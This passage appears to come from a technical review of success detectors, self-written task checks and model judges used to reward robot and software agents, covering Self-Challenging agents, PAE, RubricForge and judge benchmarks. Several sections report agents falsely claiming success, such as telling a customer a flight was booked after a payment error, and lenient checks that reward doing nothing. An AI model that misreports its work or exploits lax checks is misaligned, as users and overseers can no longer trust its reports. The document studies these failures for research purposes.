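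Scores can also shift from one goal to another. In this invented example, a developer sets a threshold of 0.8 using labelled attempts at the first goal.

| Goal | Score for a typical failure | Score for a typical success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the red block on the blue block | 0.30 | 0.95 | Correct |
| Fold the towel (possible, never described) | 0.20 | 0.60 | Misses successes |
| Stack the purple block on the blue block (no purple block) | 0.85, after stacking the red one | None | Accepts failures |

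Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix the towel but not the purple block, and raising it to 0.9 would fix the block but not the towel. Recalibrating all the scores with one formula wouldn't help either. Such formulas normally preserve the order of the scores, so a failure with the purple block would still score higher than a folded towel.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with ReWiND. They considered detecting success automatically with a threshold on its progress scores, but found this would be ineffective because the range of scores varied between unseen tasks, so they relied on an outside success signal instead. Robometer's 50% for untouched cups is a similar shift, and a threshold that suited other tasks might be too low for that one. Task length can also matter. *OSReward* (2026) found that the false positive rate of models judging software agents rose from 20% to 37% on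 attempts longer than 16 steps, because the last few screenshots could not show whether the whole task was complete.

The agent's behaviour changes as well. VLAW's judge was fine-tuned only in the first round, while the policy kept training on videos the judge accepted. If a type of failure scored above 0.8, the policy could produce it more often in the second round, and the judge would have no new labels to correct the mistake. AGILE's classifier, in contrast, kept training on the agent's latest states.

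A separate threshold for each goal would deal with the shifts in scores, but setting one normally requires labelled attempts at that goal. BiMI's threshold, for example, comes from recordings that match their instructions. Goals known to be impossible don't need this labelling. A developer could ask the robot to stack a purple block that isn't there, let it practise, and set the threshold above the scores it reaches. This would be risky for an unfamiliar goal that might be possible, because a success, such as the robot's first folded towel, would raise the threshold for that goal.

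## Software agents that write and check their own tasks

A separate success test for each goal is easier to write in software than in robotics, because a program can read the relevant state directly. If the goal is to return a skateboard to an online shop, a few lines of code can look up the order and check for the return. Someone still has to write that code for every goal. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the agent's own language model write both the tasks and the code that checks them.

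### A task with its own tests

The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It worked in four environments. In Retail and Airline, both from the benchmark τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated customers and changes database records. In Calculation, it combines tools to do jobs such as decoding a message. In Web Browsing, it looks up facts on made-up web pages.

In Retail, the model writes a task as follows:

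1. It receives a customer's ID and uses the shop's tools to look up the account and its orders.
2. It writes an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases, which are near misses that the function should reject.
3. A program resets the database and runs the code. It keeps the task only if all the code runs, the example solution passes the check and every failure case fails it.
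4. If the task doesn't meet these conditions, the model receives the error message and can revise the task.

The same model then attempts the tasks that survive, and the checking function gives a reward of 1 or 0. In one good example, a customer wants to return a skateboard and get the refund through PayPal. The function checks that the order lists the right item for return and the right payment method.

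### Orders that do not exist

The model cannot see the database until it calls a tool, but the documentation shows roughly what an order number looks like. The model can therefore write "return order #W000001" when the shop has no such order. The sentence is fluent, and the task would be possible if the database contained that order, much as "grasp a cat" is possible in a room with a cat. Although the prompt includes an instruction in capital letters not to make up order numbers, some of the model's checking functions still looked up orders that didn't exist.

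*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to use websites. A language model proposed the tasks, and a vision-language model normally judged success. In one experiment, checking functions written by Claude 3 Sonnet replaced this judge. The functions often required the agent to reach a web address that didn't exist, so no behaviour could earn the reward, even if the instruction was reasonable. This made most tasks impossible to learn.

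As with the impossible goals in Little-Zoo, an exact check never gives a reward for the missing order, so the agent only wastes its attempts. The example solution is meant to prevent this. If the model cannot produce a sequence of actions that passes its own check, the program discards the task.

### What each test removed

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of generating Retail tasks. In their version of PAE, the model wrote only an instruction, using the tool documentation without exploring the database. The other three let the model explore the database and added the checking function, the example solution and the failure cases one at a time. One of the researchers then read the agent's attempts at the tasks and judged whether each reward was right.

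| Variant | Tasks that passed the automatic tests | Main problem in the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PAE, instruction only | No tests | Ambiguous or impossible tasks |
| With a checking function | 47.7% | Checks that no action could satisfy |
| With a function and a solution | 9.5% | False positives from lenient checks |
| With a function, a solution and failure cases | 5.2% | Incomplete instructions |

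Adding only a checking function made little difference. Requiring a working solution removed many of the impossible tasks but led to more false positives. Adding the failure cases then removed all the false positives among the attempts that the researcher read.

The paper calls an attempt a "false negative" if it earned 0 because the task was impossible or ambiguous, or because the check was wrong. Most of its false negatives come from bad tasks. For an impossible task, 0 is the correct output, so many of these attempts are true negatives as defined earlier.

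It is unclear how many attempts the researcher read. The main text gives 50 for each variant, while an appendix gives 200 for each. There were four variants, so the appendix probably means 200 in total. It also gives eight hours for the whole job, which allows 2.4 minutes per attempt for 200 attempts but only 36 seconds for 800. Finding no false positives in 50 attempts is compatible with up to about 7% of all attempts being false positives (by Wilson's method). The upper limit for the false positive rate is higher, because that rate is calculated over failed attempts only.

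### How a working solution favours lenient checks

In one task that passed with a solution but no failure cases, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The checking function tests only whether the order's status is "pending (item modified)", so the agent would earn the reward even if it exchanged the wrong item. Some other functions gave the reward even if the agent did nothing.

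Lenient checks were rare at first, but the solution test made them more common. A lenient check passes the test with almost any example solution, even a wrong one, but an exact check passes only if the model solves its own task correctly, which a small model often fails to do. If 5% of checks were lenient and always passed, and only 5% of the others passed, about half of the passing checks would be lenient.

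| Stage | Lenient checks | Other checks | Lenient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Example solution passes | 50 | about 48 | 51% |
| Failure cases also fail | 0 | about 48 | 0% |

With these invented numbers, about half of the checks that pass the solution test are lenient, even though the test didn't make any check worse. The resulting pass rates of 9.8% and 4.8% are close to the real 9.5% and 5.2%. The real share of lenient checks may be lower than half, because the failure cases may also have removed good tasks, for instance when the model wrote a "failure" that was actually correct.

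The effect depends on how well the model solves its own tasks. If it passed only 1% of the other checks, 84% of the checks kept would be lenient. If it passed half of them, about 10% would be. A stronger model should therefore end up with a smaller share of lenient checks, even if it writes them just as often. The success-rate and learning-progress filters described earlier can favour lenient checks in a similar way.

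Failure cases help filter out overly lenient checks, because a check that accepts everything also accepts near misses. In the water bottle task, a failure case that exchanged the wrong item would have exposed the faulty function. But three cases can only expose the kinds of mistakes the model includes in them. A model that omits the payment method from its check may also omit a failure case with the wrong payment method. An ensemble of classifiers with a shared error has the same weakness.

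People write lenient checks too. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent could pass 40% of the Airline benchmark's own test tasks by taking no action, and they removed these tasks from their experiments. Leaving the booking alone may have been the right response to some of the requests, but an agent that did nothing because it was confused would also have passed.

### A solution the agent cannot find

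The full set of tests still left many tasks that the agent could not reasonably complete. In one, the customer wants to return a smart thermostat with a given item number, but the instruction contains no name, email address or order number, so the agent has no way to find the account.

The task passed because the model had already looked up the order when it wrote the example solution. The solution shows only that the right tool call exists, not that someone who has read just the instruction could work it out. (The researchers also deleted order numbers from Retail instructions so that the agent would have to log in first, which may have made some instructions vaguer.) Zhou and colleagues leave this problem open. One possible test is to have a second copy of the model write a solution from the instruction alone, though a weak model would also reject many good tasks.

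The tests are also wasteful, since only 5.2% of tasks pass and the model writes about 19 for each one it keeps. The tasks that passed varied less in difficulty than the full set, as measured by the length of the example solution. When the larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the tasks, the range of difficulty hardly changed.

### Bad tasks and bad judgements

To measure how much the tests helped training, Zhou and colleagues trained the 8B model on its own tasks and compared the result with PAE. In the PAE version, the same model also judged whether its attempts had succeeded. Both methods used 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts. As in VLAW, the model learned by imitating only the attempts that counted as successes.

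In another version, Llama-3.1-70B attempted the tasks and the small model imitated all its attempts, successful or not. This training used no judgements of success, so any difference between the two methods came from the tasks.

The table gives success rates on the benchmarks' own test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | PAE, own attempts | Self-Challenging, own attempts | PAE, 70B's attempts | Self-Challenging, 70B's attempts |
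|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Web Browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% | 30.1% | 32.2% |

When the model learned from its own attempts, the Self-Challenging method nearly doubled the model's average success rate, while PAE barely changed it. Almost three quarters of the gap between the two methods comes from Web Browsing, so the averages are weak evidence about the other environments.

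In Airline, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in four tries fell from 10% to 0% after PAE training, while it stayed at 10% with the Self-Challenging method. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 tasks, so the drop would be from three tasks to none, which could be chance.

The gap between the two methods was 2.1 percentage points when the small model learned from the larger model's attempts, compared with 10.6 when it learned from its own. PAE's judge may not account for all of the 8.5-point difference, because a bad task may also do more harm when a weak model attempts it. The 70B model can respond to a vague request by looking up the account and asking sensible questions, and the small model can learn from that even if the task is impossible. The small model's own attempts at the same task may contain nothing worth copying.

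In Web Browsing, PAE's tasks were nearly as useful as the Self-Challenging ones when the 70B model attempted them, so at least some of them were useful. When the small model attempted and judged the tasks itself, training didn't help at all. The small model may have rarely succeeded, or it may have counted too many failures as successes. The published results fit either explanation.

A cleaner comparison would train two agents on the same Self-Challenging tasks, one with rewards from the executable checking functions and one with rewards from PAE's judge. Any difference would come from the judgements. If the checks were exact, counting the judge's "successes" that failed them would also give its false positive rate without human labelling.

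The original PAE experiments had gone much better. The proposer wrote tasks for well-known websites such as Amazon, which it knew from its training data. The judge, which looked at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, disagreed with people on 8.6% of attempts, about the same as the 9% error rates of LMA3's judge. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent on real websites rose from 14.9% to 22.3%. It reached 21.7% even when the proposer and judge were a small model that could complete only 1.4% of the test tasks itself. Writing tasks without exploring seems to work when the model already knows the site, and to fail when the facts are in a private database.

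Zhou, Yang and colleagues also had the judge assess each step separately, and trained the agent to imitate the steps the judge approved. This judge was too generous, and the agent ended up worse than before training. The functions with invented web addresses also gave poorer results than judging the final outcome, but the paper reports performance below the starting point only for the generous judge. This fits the idea that false rewards do more harm than impossible tasks, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

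### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Many software tasks have no executable check, either because nobody has written one or because running it would change a live system. Several studies from 2026 measured how often model judges mark failed runs as successes on such tasks, and some tried to make the judges stricter.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, left the judge's network unchanged and improved its written instructions, or rubric. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, uses it to score runs whose true outcomes are known. The model then receives the runs it misjudged, with the correct labels, and writes a new rubric. RubricForge selects the rubric that agrees best with the labels on a separate set of runs and applies it to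 new tasks.

The final rubric for τ-bench has five criteria, including whether the agent completed the request. In one run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount was incorrect, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. This run passed under the general rubric but failed under the final one.

| Rubric | Failed τ-bench runs passed | Successful τ-bench runs passed | Failed WebShop runs passed |
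|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9 of 52 (17%) | 2 of 10 | 23 of 47 (49%) |
| RubricForge | 6 of 52 (12%) | 2 of 10 | 22 of 47 (47%) |

Quinn and colleagues write that the judge passed failures "roughly half as often" on τ-bench, but the reduction is a third and comes from three runs, all on the airline tasks. The two rubrics did not differ statistically significantly in how often they agreed with the true outcomes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the judge still passed nearly half of the failures.

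The judge also rejected eight of the ten successful τ-bench runs with either rubric. With the new rubric, its false positive rate was only 12%, but six of the eight runs it passed were failures, so an agent that imitated those eight runs would mostly copy mistakes.

Quinn and colleagues report no results on infeasible tasks. One of the new criteria treats any "order not found" message as a sign of failure, so it would probably stop the judge from crediting a return of order #W000001. It would also fail an agent that correctly told the customer the order didn't exist. That is right if the goal is to return the order, but it discourages a useful response.

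### What the judge can see

The airline run with the payment error is typical of a larger set that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined. Agents wrongly claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

Judges were poor at telling these false claims from real successes. The study measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but unlike the judges, it had learned from labelled outcomes in the same benchmark.

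The evidence a judge sees can matter more than the judge's ability. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Some of the faults didn't change the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't distinguish these runs from the clean ones, because its input was identical. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, so it must have flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

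The opposite happened with PAE's generous step-by-step judge, but the tasks were very different. At the support desk, the record of each step contained the fault, while PAE's judge had to decide whether a click on a real website had brought the agent closer to its goal.

Judges also do well when they can compare a result with the correct answer. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, a 2026 study of web agents, GPT-4.1-mini checked results against the correct answers and passed only one of 43 wrong results. An impossible task has no correct result to compare with, unless someone already knows it is impossible and records that as the answer.

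Newer models may err in the other direction, by finding mistakes in successful runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges look for the decisive mistake in 47 failed runs. GPT-5.5 found no mistake in 11 of them and OpenAI's o3 found none in 13, while the GPT-6 judges missed only one. But the GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later repairs, but of two human annotators, one flagged none of the ten runs and the other flagged one. If such a judge supplied the rewards, an agent would rarely learn from a false success, but it might seldom get a reward at all.

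### False positives in training

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how judges' errors affect learning. They first had people label 931 attempts at smartphone tasks. The more permissive judges often passed attempts that ignored part of the instruction, such as finding a car park but not the nearest one, or completed only part of the task. Other attempts passed because the final screen looked right.

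They then trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward. The precision and recall figures compare each source with human labels.

| Source of reward | Precision | Recall | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% |

The executable check missed more successes than two of the judges but rarely rewarded a failure, and it produced the best agent. Part of that agent's lead may come from the test, which used the same check to measure success. The agent could have learned the check's quirks during training, while the other agents had never trained on it.

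The last two rows are a fairer comparison, because GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall. GPT-5.2 made fewer false positives and more false negatives, and its agent scored 2.7 points higher. But this advantage depends on comparing each agent at its best point in training. At the end of training, the two were level on the full set of tasks. GPT-5-mini's agent beat GPT-5.2's even though GPT-5-mini had lower precision, so avoiding false positives was not enough by itself.

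Wang and colleagues also combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. Accepting an attempt when at least three methods voted for success gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. The false positive rate on the set's 439 failures works out to about 12% with three votes and 4% with five. Wang and colleagues did not train an agent with either rule, so it is unknown whether having fewer false rewards would be worth losing a quarter of the real ones.
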